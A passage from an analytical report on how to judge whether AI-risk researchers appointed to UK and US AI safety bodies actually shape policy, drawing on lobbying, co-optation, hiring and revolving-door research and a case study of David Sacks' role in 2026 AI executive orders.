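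A decision that an appointee prevents leaves even less evidence, unless the abandoned plan had already produced documents. For example, if a department invited suppliers to build a chatbot and withdrew the invitation soon after a dated AISI test, with no budget cut or change of minister to explain the withdrawal, that would be fair evidence of influence.

### CAISI after it stopped publishing

The American centre, CAISI, stopped publishing its test results in 2026, which makes its record harder to assess. The White House did not answer a reporter's specific questions about the centre for *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

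The same article compares the centre with the federal road safety agency, whose researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. An outsider can trace how such a crash test leads to a rule. CAISI's tests were voluntary for companies even when it published results, and since the halt outsiders have been unable to see the results either. The administration had also not explained how it would monitor the safety promises that AI companies made to Trump in September. That monitoring might have given outsiders another way to trace the centre's work.

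Bayes' rule shows how much the halt matters. Suppose an analyst again starts with a probability of 0.30 that a CAISI researcher has influence, then finds no public output. While the centre is publishing, the probability of finding none might be 0.3 if the researcher has influence and 0.8 if not, so the analyst should lower the estimate to about 0.14. After the halt, nearly everyone at the centre lacks public output, so the two probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.99, and the estimate falls only to 0.29. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar contrast.

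The periods before and after the halt in American publishing should therefore be assessed separately. A lack of publications before the halt counts against a claim of influence, but afterwards it is weak evidence either way. Treating both periods alike would make British researchers look more influential than American ones simply because AISI still publishes.

Some evidence can still become public in other ways. Companies may describe tests that CAISI ran on their models, though they have little reason to mention bad results. Officials' answers to Congress could reveal when a finding was made and who received it. If the centre resumes publishing, the dates on its older reports would show which ones officials already had when they made their decisions.

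## Signs of a seat without a say

An appointee may meet ministers every month and still give advice that has no effect on policy. Political scientists who study lobbying also struggle to tell contact from influence, and their terms for the distinction apply well to government posts.

### Getting past the gatekeeper

In *Conceptualising the policy engagement of interest groups*, Halpin and Fraussen (2017) separate access from involvement and prominence. Involvement is contact a group can start whenever it likes, such as answering an open consultation. They adopt Anne Binderkrantz and Helene Pedersen's definition of access, which requires a group to enter a political arena by passing a threshold that politicians, civil servants or journalists control. A prominent group is one officials think of without prompting, as when a minister says "the farm lobby" and means the National Farmers Union.

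An AI researcher who sends evidence to a consultation counts as involved, while one appointed by a minister to a closed committee has access. An institute is prominent if the minister's staff call it whenever they want to know what "the safety people" think. A government post is almost by definition a form of access, because the government controls who gets it. Counting appointments therefore measures access at best, and Halpin and Fraussen agree with earlier scholars that influence is best measured one issue at a time.

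Media attention is a poor substitute for access or influence. In Denmark, civil society organisations grew from 29 to 42 per cent of active organisations between 1975 and 2010 and became more visible in the press, but according to Binderkrantz, business and other economic groups kept a high share of the seats on public councils and boards over that period.

In *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union*, Bouwen (2001) argued that officials grant access as part of a trade. Companies supply "access goods", meaning information that the EU institutions need to make policy, and get access in return. In the 2002 version, he argued that the European Commission, which drafts the laws, most needs technical expertise. Doherty (2013) similarly argued that American agency heads set up expert committees in technical fields because this makes expertise easier to acquire.

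If access is a trade, the government gives a researcher access in return for her information and owes her nothing more when it decides. Her access should also shrink once officials can get the same information elsewhere. She may also be supplying legitimacy, which Halpin and Fraussen count among the goods that policy makers want. A government under attack for ignoring AI risk may value her name on its committee more than anything she says there.

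### Why a government gives a seat and concedes nothing

The classic account of this is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in the American South. Selznick used the term "co-optation" for bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability.

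He distinguished formal from informal co-optation. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives outsiders public positions because people doubt its legitimacy or because it needs an orderly way to reach them. The outsiders share responsibility for what it does but get little power over it. In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly gives way to people who could hurt it, since an open concession would damage its claim to act for everyone. The authority gave farmers places in local associations that helped carry out its programmes. Its real concessions went to the established agricultural interests around the state colleges and the Farm Bureau, which got it to change its policy on public ownership of land around the reservoirs.

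On this account, a well-publicised appointment should, if anything, make an observer slightly more suspicious of formal co-optation. The inference is weak because governments also publicise appointments that matter.

Christina Boswell's *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration research in Britain, Germany and the European Commission, distinguishes three ways an organisation may use research. It may use research to solve a problem, to gain credibility from being seen to have experts (which she called the legitimising use), or to support a position it already holds against opponents (the substantiating use).

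The signs depend on what officials want from the research. Officials who want to solve a problem care about the content of the research, put the researchers close to the people who decide, and may not publicise the work. Officials who want credibility will advertise the research unit, but it can be far removed from any decision. An organisation arguing for a settled position tends to quote the findings that help and leave out the rest. One report can serve all three purposes for different officials, so it is safer to classify each use of an expert's work than to classify the expert.

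### Five checks on a seat

These theories suggest five things to look up about an advisory post.

| Check | More likely if the seat gives access only | More likely if its holder can affect decisions | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| When officials ask for advice | After they have settled the policy | While they are still comparing options | Dates on requests, drafts and announcements |
| Who sets the agenda | The department, with awkward topics outside the remit | The holder can put items on it | Terms of reference, charters, agendas |
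| Whether anyone must reply | No one has to answer | A named official must accept the advice or explain why not | Statutes, published responses |
| Whether the record shows dissent | Only an agreed summary appears | Minutes or reports give the minority's reasons | Minutes, annexes, resignation letters |
| How often the holder meets the decision-maker | Seldom, or only at ceremonies | Regularly, and shortly before decisions | Meeting disclosures, diaries, visitor logs |

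Every quarter, British departments publish a list of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations, briefly stating the purpose of each. The lists leave out ministers' meetings with their own officials. A think-tank researcher who joins AISI therefore disappears from the lists just when she probably starts to see ministers more often, and a simple count of listed meetings would show her access falling.

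American records cover committees better than individual advisers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees to have a charter, announce meetings in advance and keep minutes, and it normally opens their meetings to the public. A notice in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal, cited the Act when announcing an open virtual meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The General Services Administration also runs a public database in which agencies estimate how many of a committee's recommendations they have adopted and state whether they tell the committee what they did with its advice. Agencies have some reason to overstate these figures. Neither the Act nor the database covers an individual adviser who telephones the President.

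British law required the Home Secretary to consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before moving a drug to another legal class, but not to follow its advice. In 2008 a majority of the council recommended leaving cannabis in Class C. Gordon Brown, then Prime Minister, had already let it be known that he favoured the stricter Class B, and the government announced that change on the day it published the council's report. The council does well on three checks, because ministers had to consult it, they answered in public, and its report showed that members disagreed. The government still rejected its advice, and only the check on timing would have predicted that.

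### Whether committee seats change outcomes

Most quantitative research in this field explains who gets a seat. Steven Balla and John Wright (2001), in *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied appointments to the council that advises the Environmental Protection Agency on drinking water. They argued that Congress uses such committees to monitor agencies through the interest groups it already deals with, and the appointments fitted that argument. This shows that seats can follow existing political strength, so a group with many seats and many successes may owe both to that strength.

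Committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) come closer to providing a test of outcomes, because they vote on specific questions before the agency decides. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (2023), Joseph Daval and colleagues compared votes with decisions from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the vote in 88 per cent of cases. It approved the drug after about 97 per cent of favourable votes and about a third of unfavourable ones.

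Dahl's formula would then put the committees' power at roughly 0.97 − 0.33 = 0.64, which is very large. The true figure must be smaller, because the committee and the agency's staff look at the same clinical trials, and a drug that clearly fails would get both a bad vote and a refusal even if the vote had no effect. The study doesn't show how much smaller. The agency could also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it, since it usually chooses whether to convene a committee, and it convened them less often as the period went on.

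In an older study of the same committees, Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. To test whether particular members made a difference, they recalculated the votes without those who had financial conflicts of interest. The margin usually became less favourable to the drug under review, but the majority did not change at any of the meetings. This is close to the ideal test of a researcher's influence on an AI committee, which would compare the committee's advice with and without her. Recalculating votes, however, misses any effect she has by persuading other members before they vote. Bodies that advise on AI also seldom vote on yes-or-no questions, so even this limited evidence is hard to collect about them.

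### David Sacks after the White House

David Sacks comes from outside the risk network and opposes much of what its members want. In March 2026 he left his post as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency but stayed on PCAST, so he is a useful comparison for researchers who have only an advisory seat.

David Sacks lost his post as AI and crypto czar but kept a seat he already had, as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. An administration official confirmed to The Daily Signal that he was no longer czar. The executive order printed in the Federal Register's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025) had made the holder of the AI post a co-chair of the council in January 2025. A letter from members of Congress on Representative Foushee's website (2026), dated five weeks before the move, already addressed him as "Chairman Sacks".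 Some of the coverage nevertheless presented the council as a promotion. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* quoted a senior adviser to the President who said that Sacks "will always be his crypto and AI czar".

Sacks told Bloomberg Television that he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. The 130-day limit applies to each 365-day period, and he had been there for fourteen months, so the rule may not be the whole explanation. He also lost his role in day-to-day work. By June, Axios reported, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on his agenda inside the White House.

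A seat on the council carries little formal power. Members advise the President without pay, and the order does not require anyone to reply to them. But the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the President to tell Congress, within a year of a presidential committee's public report, what he proposes to do about it or why he will not act. The co-chairs have somewhat more power than ordinary members because they can give the council tasks and ask agencies for information. Under the order, the council expires in January 2027 unless the President extends it.

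The administration also does not seem to have relied on the council. Trump did not name its first 13 outside members until 25 March 2026, according to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, and almost all of them were current or former heads of technology companies. By then he had published his AI action plan and signed an order against state AI laws, so they could not have advised on either as a council. The Super Intelligence Force, not the council, chose the topic of the council's report on AI risks in October, according to UA.News' *President Trump's task force to commission report on AI risks*. Sacks was partly on both sides of that request, because Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists him among the force's outside participants.

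Sacks helped to stop an executive order in May, although his formal position after March suggested he would have little influence. The draft order set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most capable models for up to 90 days before release, and the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to watch Trump sign it on Thursday 21 May. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Sacks telephoned Trump that morning, and that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. They quote an official who said that Sacks acted "unbeknownst to anybody".

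There were other possible causes. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that Trump "just hates regulation". Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Gulf News) reported that Musk denied killing the order. Trump's dislike of regulation can't be the full explanation, because he already disliked it on Wednesday, when the invitations went out. The calls are the obvious candidates for what changed his mind overnight, but the public record doesn't separate one caller's effect from another's.

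Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had secured a 30-day testing window and a voluntary framework, and he and Baasch had pushed for a clause ruling out compulsory licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein's account of the leaked May draft shows that the scheme was already voluntary and the draft already included the same licensing clause. The cut in the testing window from 90 days to 30 is evidence of what Sacks' call achieved, but the other two terms are not. He may have got them into an earlier version or stopped others from removing them.

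Sacks also failed to get what he apparently wanted most, which was no order at all. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, with reviving the order alongside Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, despite Sacks's resistance. It seems fair to say that he delayed and weakened the order but could not prevent it.

This is influence, but very little of it seems to have come from the council. Trump also took a call from Musk, who was not among the members named in March. John Martinis, a physicist, had the same kind of membership as Zuckerberg, but Axios doesn't name him among the callers. Sacks kept what Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls "direct access to the president", and he would probably have kept it without a seat. An AI risk researcher appointed to the same council would get only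 what the order grants.

### When access turns into influence slowly

A defender of advisory seats could reply that Trump took the call because of the year Sacks had already spent advising him. Carol Weiss argued more generally in *Research for Policy's Sake* (1977) that research seldom settles a decision, but its ideas spread among officials and gradually change what they regard as a problem. An appointee might spread ideas in the same way in person, and a study of only the first year would miss the effect.

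This claim is plausible, but it is also a convenient defence of any adviser with no visible results. Testing it requires a date by which the effect should have appeared and a comparison with officials who did not have the adviser. Suppose that 10 per cent of a department's papers on AI discuss loss of human control before a researcher arrives, and 40 per cent do two years later. If the share in a similar department without such an adviser rises from 10 to 30 per cent over the same period, most of the increase would probably have happened anyway, and she might explain the remaining 10 points or so. The estimate fails if the two departments faced different events or if her ideas also reached the other department.

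Andy Burnham's change of tone on AI in the second half of 2026 may be an example of this kind of slow influence. If ministers who had no contact with AISI changed their language as much as he did, the institute's framing can't explain much of his change.

Trust is harder to observe than vocabulary. Repeating the five checks over time can help, since a trusted adviser should start to hear about plans earlier and get questions outside her remit. A rising rate of accepted advice is less informative, because she may be recommending what the minister already wants, as Dahl's chameleons do. A case where the minister had put a contrary view in writing and then sided with the adviser would be stronger evidence.

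The department can also change the researcher. After years inside it, she may come to see the problem as her colleagues do, and they will then accept her advice because she no longer asks for anything difficult. Comparing her advice with what she published before the appointment would show the shift.

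## Signs that a person was hired for scarce skills

A government can appoint an adviser with very little effort or money. Hiring someone for a technical post takes more of both, because the employer has to write a job description, follow the recruitment rules and fund a salary. These steps leave records, which are evidence of what the employer wanted at the time.

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether a department would have been just as willing to hire an equally skilled researcher with no link to the risk network, though nobody can observe this directly.

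| Evidence | Why it suggests a scarce skill | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A technical job description | The employer listed things that few people can do | Someone wrote it around a chosen candidate |
| Open competition | A stranger could have beaten the favourite | The panel shared the favourite's background |
| Special pay or fast-track authority | The employer convinced a regulator or finance department that ordinary terms would fail | Managers like to avoid slow procedures |
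| A long vacancy | The employer looked and found nobody suitable | A hiring freeze, slow vetting or a political dispute |
| Duties spent on testing | The employer uses the skill every day | The holder also advises informally |
| A successor with the same skills and no tie | The employer replaced the skill and did without the tie | Candidates with ties turned the job down |

An appointment will seldom show all six signs. Fast-track authority usually relaxes the rules on open competition, so a department that urgently needs specialists may use that authority and, as a result, show weaker evidence of open competition.

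### What the adverts ask for

In 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for researchers to join its Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models stay reliable when a model can recognise a test or hide its reasoning. The advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, required research scientists to have worked directly with large language models, for example by auditing or fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose). Engineers had to write production-quality code and have experience of running such models at scale. Applicants could face up to six stages of selection, including a technical assessment and a research interview, which would have made it hard to get the job mainly through connections.

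Most of the duties were technical too, such as designing experiments and building research software. Testers could also review a developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, before the developer decided whether to release it. This brings a tester close to an important decision, although the company makes it.

Among the experience AISI called a "useful signal" but did not require was training in technical AI safety through a programme such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of work on catastrophic risk, has given MATS grants. A MATS graduate therefore gains a relevant skill and a tie to the risk network from the same few months of training. If AISI hires her, we can't tell from her CV whether the skill, the tie or both influenced the decision.

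CAISI advertised for technical staff to test American and foreign models, run machine-learning experiments, build software and brief officials. In a separate notice, it sought someone to evaluate AI models used in biology "in accordance with the AI Action Plan", the Trump administration's July 2025 policy document. The government had decided the subject of the biology work before it chose the person, which fits expertise supply well.

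Posts in the same unit can require very different skills. When the U.S. Commerce Department announced Paul Christiano's appointment to the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2024, it also named Mara Quintero Campbell, who had managed internal operations for 300 staff at another agency, to run the institute's operations. Mark Latonero, who had worked on international AI policy at the White House, took charge of relations with other countries. The institute may well have hired all three for their skills, but a shortage of people who can test AI models could explain only Christiano's appointment.

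### Recruitment outside the usual rules

The Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments to the British civil service, may allow exceptions to open competition when the service's needs justify them. According to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), AISI approached the Commission in 2024 wanting to hire people who were used to starting work about a week after applying. The science department argued that the institute had to begin work quickly and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

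The Commission agreed to try "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without the usual competition, as long as the type of role and the method of selection stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had to pass technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the results, expanded the pilot and later raised the number of exceptions the department could use.

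AISI had to persuade an outside regulator, so this is fairly strong evidence that the skills were scarce. But the Commission was describing a scheme it was proud of, and it did not say how many people AISI hired this way. An exception also removes the best protection against favouritism. A manager who can hire in a week will tend to think first of people she already knows, and in a field this small she may know them through the risk network.

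A public advert doesn't prove that there was a formal competition. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute advertised a post of 12 to 24 months on terms labelled "Temporary (not fair and open)". Someone who enters the civil service by exception normally has to win an open competition to become permanent, and winning one is better evidence of merit than the first appointment. The Civil Service Commission publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (director) and above, which leaves out most researchers because they are well below that grade.

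The United States has a similar shortcut. For CAISI's technical posts, NIST used direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the normal procedure in occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Under CAISI's notice, nobody rates or ranks the applicants, military veterans get no preference, and everyone who meets the minimum requirements is referred to the official who chooses. The lower of the two grades required only one year of suitable technical experience at a fairly senior level, so the official could choose an exceptional engineer or a friend who met the minimum.

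Direct-hire authority alone is a weak sign of scarce skills, because NIST uses it broadly. CAISI also used it to recruit a social scientist to manage partnerships with AI laboratories, a post that is not mainly about testing. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025), a notice for a supervisor of AI evaluation, was open to the public for only six days, from 16 to 22 January 2025, which helps anyone who knew it was coming.

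AISI's nationality rules are more informative because they differ between technical and non-technical staff. According to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Applicants for non-technical roles have to meet the ordinary civil service requirements. If AISI had relaxed the rules to bring in allies, it would have had at least as much reason to relax them for policy staff.

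### Pay, vacancies and successors

The AI Security Institute's salaries have two parts, a civil service base and a "technical allowance". In the 2026 advert, Level 4 staff earned £85,000 to £95,000, including a base of £44,195. At Level 7, the allowance of £73,475 was slightly more than the base. Levels 6 and 7 had the same base, so they differed in pay only because of the allowance. The government was paying about twice its normal rate for the grade to get people with these skills.

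AISI's pay scale also shows the limits of what the state would pay. It ran from £85,000 at the bottom of Level 4 to £135,000 at the top of Level 6 in both 2024 and 2026, because the allowance shrank by as much as base pay rose. An employer desperate for staff would usually raise its offer, but a public body may not be allowed to. AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much. For comparison, SURA's *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist* offered $80,000 to $150,000 for work alongside NIST's staff, though the advert doesn't link the job to CAISI.

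High pay is evidence that the government wanted the person and had to compete for her. It doesn't show why the government wanted her, since a minister could also overpay an ally. An allowance that covers every technical post at a given level is better evidence of scarcity than one negotiated for a single appointee.

Long vacancies are harder to interpret. In late November 2026 AISI listed no open technical roles, which could mean that it had found enough people or run out of money to hire. CAISI had lacked a permanent director since July, but the White House had reportedly taken an interest in who held the post, so either a political disagreement or a shortage of candidates could explain the gap.

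A successor's background can help show whether an appointee was hired for scarce skills. To succeed Collin Burns, the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, an experienced manager of science without a comparable record in AI research. The department apparently didn't consider hands-on skill in AI evaluation essential for a director, which weakens the claim that it had picked Burns only because almost nobody else could do the job. At AISI, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal were no longer research leaders by November 2026. If the people who took over their duties had similar skills and no links to the risk network, that would suggest the institute had valued the skills.

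### The candidate-pool test

Suppose that a testing unit hires ten researchers and six of them have ties to the risk network. Whether this suggests favouritism depends on how common ties are in the candidate pool, meaning the people who could have done the job and might have taken it. If the unit ignores ties and a share p of the pool has them, the chance of at least six among ten hires is:

P(6 or more) = sum, for k = 6 to 10, of C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

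Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of ten. If 40 per cent of the pool has ties, six or more of the ten hires will have them about 17 per cent of the time, so that result is not unusual. If only 10 per cent of the pool has ties, the chance is about 0.015 per cent, or one in 6,800, and the analyst should look for another explanation.

The same ten hires can therefore look innocent or highly suspicious, depending on who counts as qualified. The shares in this table are invented.

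| Who counts as qualified | Share with ties | Expected number in ten hires | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can build machine-learning software | 10% | 1 | 0.015% |
| People who have published research on language models | 20% | 2 | 0.6% |
| People who have tested models for dangerous abilities | 40% | 4 | 17% |
| The same testers, if they would also accept a government salary | 57% | 5.7 | 56% |

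Because the choice of pool matters so much, the analyst should define it before looking at the hires. The employer's written requirements are a reasonable place to start. AISI required hands-on research with language models, which many people in universities and companies have done. It treated experience of alignment evaluations only as a useful signal. A pool limited to people with that experience would be much smaller, and its members would probably have many more ties to the risk network. But if staff from that network wrote the requirements, they may already favour people like themselves. The analyst can check this by asking researchers outside the network which requirements are necessary for the job.

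The bottom row of the table shows why willingness matters. Suppose 40 per cent of the qualified people have ties, and half of them would take a government salary because they care about the risks, while only a quarter of the others would. People with ties would make up 57 per cent of those available, without any favour from the employer. A biased panel that doubled the odds of choosing a candidate with ties would also raise their share of the hires from 40 to 57 per cent. Because the share is the same in both cases, an analyst needs to know who applied and who turned down an offer.

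Ten hires are also too few to detect moderate favouritism. If 40 per cent of the pool has ties, an analyst who wants less than a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm would need at least eight of the ten hires to have ties before inferring favouritism. The biased panel would produce that many only about 13 per cent of the time. Referrals make favouritism harder to detect because the formula assumes that each hire is independent. If the first researcher recommends three former colleagues, clusters of people with ties will be more common than the formula predicts, even if all four are excellent.

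No published figure seems to exist for the share of AI evaluation and alignment researchers who have received money from the risk network's funders. Without one, nobody can apply the test to AISI or CAISI with confidence. The available counts cover only the number of people already in the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Using these counts as the hiring pool would probably overstate how common ties are, because they leave out engineers elsewhere who could have learned to test models.

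A survey could supply the missing number. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers. If a random sample of that size found that 40 per cent had received such funding, the margin of error would be about nine points either way, which is small enough to distinguish a 40 per cent share from a 10 per cent share. A survey of volunteers would be less reliable, because people close to the network may be more likely to answer.

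### Studies that separate skills from connections

Economists have studied a similar problem with lobbyists, whose clients may pay for what they know or whom they know. Former congressional staff usually have both expertise and connections, so their high earnings alone can't show which one clients are paying for.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, looked for an event that would remove a connection and leave the skill untouched. They followed lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress, and recorded what happened to their revenue when that politician left office. In simplified form, their model was:

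log revenue of lobbyist i at time t = α(i) + β × P(i, t) + controls

P is the number of serving politicians the lobbyist used to work for. The term α(i) captures everything about the lobbyist that stays constant, including talent, so β measures the value of the connection. The controls account for changes in the fortunes of each party and each chamber of Congress.

Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office, or about $182,000 a year for the median lobbyist in this group. Their revenue had not been falling beforehand, and it was still about 20 per cent lower three years later. The loss was 36 per cent if the senator had served on the powerful Finance Committee. Connections to members of the House of Representatives had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. The Senate result is based on only 88 lobbyists,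 but the timing of the loss is hard to explain by a change in skill.

The same design would suit government appointees. If a researcher owes her position to a minister's trust, departments should lose interest in her when he leaves, but his departure should make little difference if she owes it to her ability to test models. A decline in interest would show that her relationship with the minister mattered, but it wouldn't show that her tie to a funder did.

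Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tried to measure the value of both expertise and connections, using American lobbying records from 1999 to 2008 that covered about 37,000 lobbyists. They counted a lobbyist as a specialist if most of her work concerned a narrow range of issues, and as connected to a politician if she had given money to his campaign. Contracts with a relevant specialist on the team were worth about 3 to 5 per cent more than similar contracts without one, while a relevant connection added 8 to 10 per cent. In a separate analysis of experienced lobbyists, specialists earned no premium.

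Lobbyists also tended to follow the politicians they were connected to from one issue to another. For example, if a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists who had donated to him became more likely to work on defence. Expertise in health would not easily explain that change.

Expertise still mattered in connections across party lines. Of the non-specialists connected to a typical politician, 17 per cent belonged to the opposing party, and the share among specialists was about nine percentage points higher. A politician who wants reliable information has a reason to seek out opponents who know a subject well, because their accounts can expose an ally's exaggerations. A politician who wants to do favours for friends has no particular reason to do so.

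This comparison could be adapted to AI appointments. In an invented example, a government sympathetic to the risk network gives 40 per cent of its technical posts and 30 per cent of its policy posts to people with ties to the network. A hostile government then takes over, and people with ties make up 35 per cent of its new technical hires and 5 per cent of its new policy hires. The new government evidently avoids people with ties when it can, and accepts them where it needs their skills. If the share had fallen by a similar amount in both kinds of post, that would suggest that scarce skills had not helped people with ties get hired.

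### What the research on financial regulators adds

Financial regulators resemble AI testers more closely than lobbyists do, since they inspect private companies that could hire them for more money. There are two competing accounts of how the prospect of those jobs affects regulators. In the "quid pro quo" account, a regulator goes easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. In the "regulatory schooling" account, banks want people who understand the rules, so regulators gain by learning complicated rules or even making them more complicated.

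Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of current and former American banking regulators. More regulators moved to the private sector while enforcement was strict, and even more people joined the regulatory agencies. This fits the schooling account better than the idea that banks rewarded leniency, since in that case fewer regulators should have moved. Lucca and colleagues called this evidence "admittedly naïve", because totals can't show what an individual regulator did for an individual bank.

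They also found that regulators with more education left sooner. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. If AI testing bodies lose their best researchers quickly, it may simply be because other employers want the same skills.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial companies that hired former regulators, using data on executives from 2001 to 2015. When a company announced such a hire, its shares rose on average by 0.6 per cent more than its industry's. Investors would welcome either expertise or political favours, so the rise alone doesn't distinguish between them. But company-specific share price volatility fell in the next quarter by about 7.5 per cent of its average level. Companies also borrowed less. Shive and Forster found little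 sign that regulators imposed fewer penalties or smaller fines on these companies, though they could examine only publicly disclosed actions.

Volatility did not fall when companies hired executives who had no regulatory experience or who came from an agency that did not regulate the company. It also did not fall when a chief executive gained regulatory experience by winning election to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank. Shive and Forster concluded that companies hired their former regulators because they already saw a need to reduce risk. The comparison doesn't fully separate skills from connections, because someone from the company's own regulator knows both its rules and its inspectors.

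A government that has just become worried about AI may hire a safety researcher and tighten its policy in the same month. The researcher would then look influential, even though the government's worry led to both decisions and the policy would have changed without her.

The findings don't transfer directly to AI researchers. Lobbyists have connections to politicians with power over a decision, while a researcher's tie may be to a foundation that has none. AISI also pays staff by level, so their salaries don't show how much a connection is worth. Most of these studies follow people leaving government, whereas AI researchers are usually entering it. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports on research in which regulators hired from industry favoured their former employers, though the favouritism faded over time. Testers who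 once worked for OpenAI or Anthropic might behave similarly, so their early decisions deserve the closest look.

### When supplying the experts is a form of influence

The candidate-pool test doesn't account for funders' role in creating the pool. If foundations worried about catastrophic risk paid to train most of the people who can test AI systems for it, they may not need to place anyone in government, because nearly all the candidates for a government testing job would already share their view of what to test.

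Blanes i Vidal and his co-authors cite a political science theory by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff that treats lobbying as a "legislative subsidy". In their account, interest groups give expert help to legislators who already agree with them. The help lets the legislators do more of what both sides want, without changing anyone's mind. A foundation that trains AI testers may be giving governments a similar subsidy.

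Comparing an appointee with the runner-up would miss the effect of a programme that trained both of them. Suppose two candidates for a post came through the same training programme, and the department will test models for loss of human control with probability 0.7 whichever of them it hires. Neither has any influence compared with the other. Without the programme, the department would have hired a cybersecurity specialist, and the probability would have been 0.3. The programme's funders therefore raised the probability by 0.4, although they had no part in the appointment and the department chose purely on skill.

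I think this argument is correct up to a point, but not if it implies that all training is a bid for power. Universities train the economists who work in finance ministries, and medical charities fund research posts whose holders later advise on public health. Training always passes on some assumptions along with the skill. Four questions help distinguish a funder's influence from the ordinary education of specialists.

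One sign is that graduates of risk-funded programmes do much the same work as equally skilled people who trained elsewhere. If a researcher from such a programme and one from a university security group would propose similar tests, the funder has supplied labour. If the first spends half her budget testing whether models might deceive their developers and the second spends almost nothing on it, the training has probably affected the work.

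The funder's aim also matters. A foundation might pay for research training without caring where the graduates go, or it might choose people for their interest in policy and pay them while they work in government, as the Horizon fellowship does. The second is better evidence that the funder sought influence, though such attempts can fail, and a funder with no such plan can change policy by accident.

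It also matters whether the government could have found experts elsewhere. In 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described the US government as "cultivating the talent pool", and AISI has since helped fund alignment research through grants. A government that trains some of its own experts can choose among people with different assumptions. If it could hire only from programmes supported by one group of funders, those funders would have more power over what it tests, and could increase that power by changing what the programmes teach.

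Finally, the appointee's instructions may limit how much her training affects her work. CAISI's biology evaluator has to work within the AI Action Plan, while AISI tells recruits they will have "freedom to pursue research bets". A funder's assumptions are therefore more likely to shape the work at AISI than at CAISI, unless the network had already helped write the plan that CAISI follows.

The best available test would compare people who only just got into a training programme with people who only just missed a place. The two groups should be similar in ability and outlook when they apply, so later differences are probably due to the programme. If 12 per cent of the first group and 4 per cent of the second worked for a testing body five years later, the programme would have increased the supply of testers. To find out whether it also changed what governments test, researchers would have to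 compare the two groups' work. For example, they could ask both groups to plan how to spend the same testing budget, and have judges who don't know their backgrounds assess the plans. Similar plans would support the view that the programme mainly teaches a skill. If the programme's graduates gave much more of the budget to the risks that its funders emphasise, supplying experts would be a plausible route to influence, though officials would still have to adopt the plans.

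## Why ties to risk networks are hard to code

The candidate-pool test checks whether people with ties to the risk network hold more posts than their share of qualified candidates would predict. To run it, an analyst has to decide who has a tie, which depends on where the network ends. Sociologists call this the boundary specification problem, after the title of a 1983 chapter by Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky.

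### Where the network ends

Marin and Wellman (2009), in *Social Network Analysis*, describe three ways to draw a network's boundary. An analyst can go by position and include everyone who works for certain organisations or holds a certain kind of job. An analyst can also go by events and include, for example, everyone who attended at least two specialist conferences in three years. The third way is to go by relations, starting with a few people who clearly belong, then adding their collaborators, then the collaborators' collaborators.

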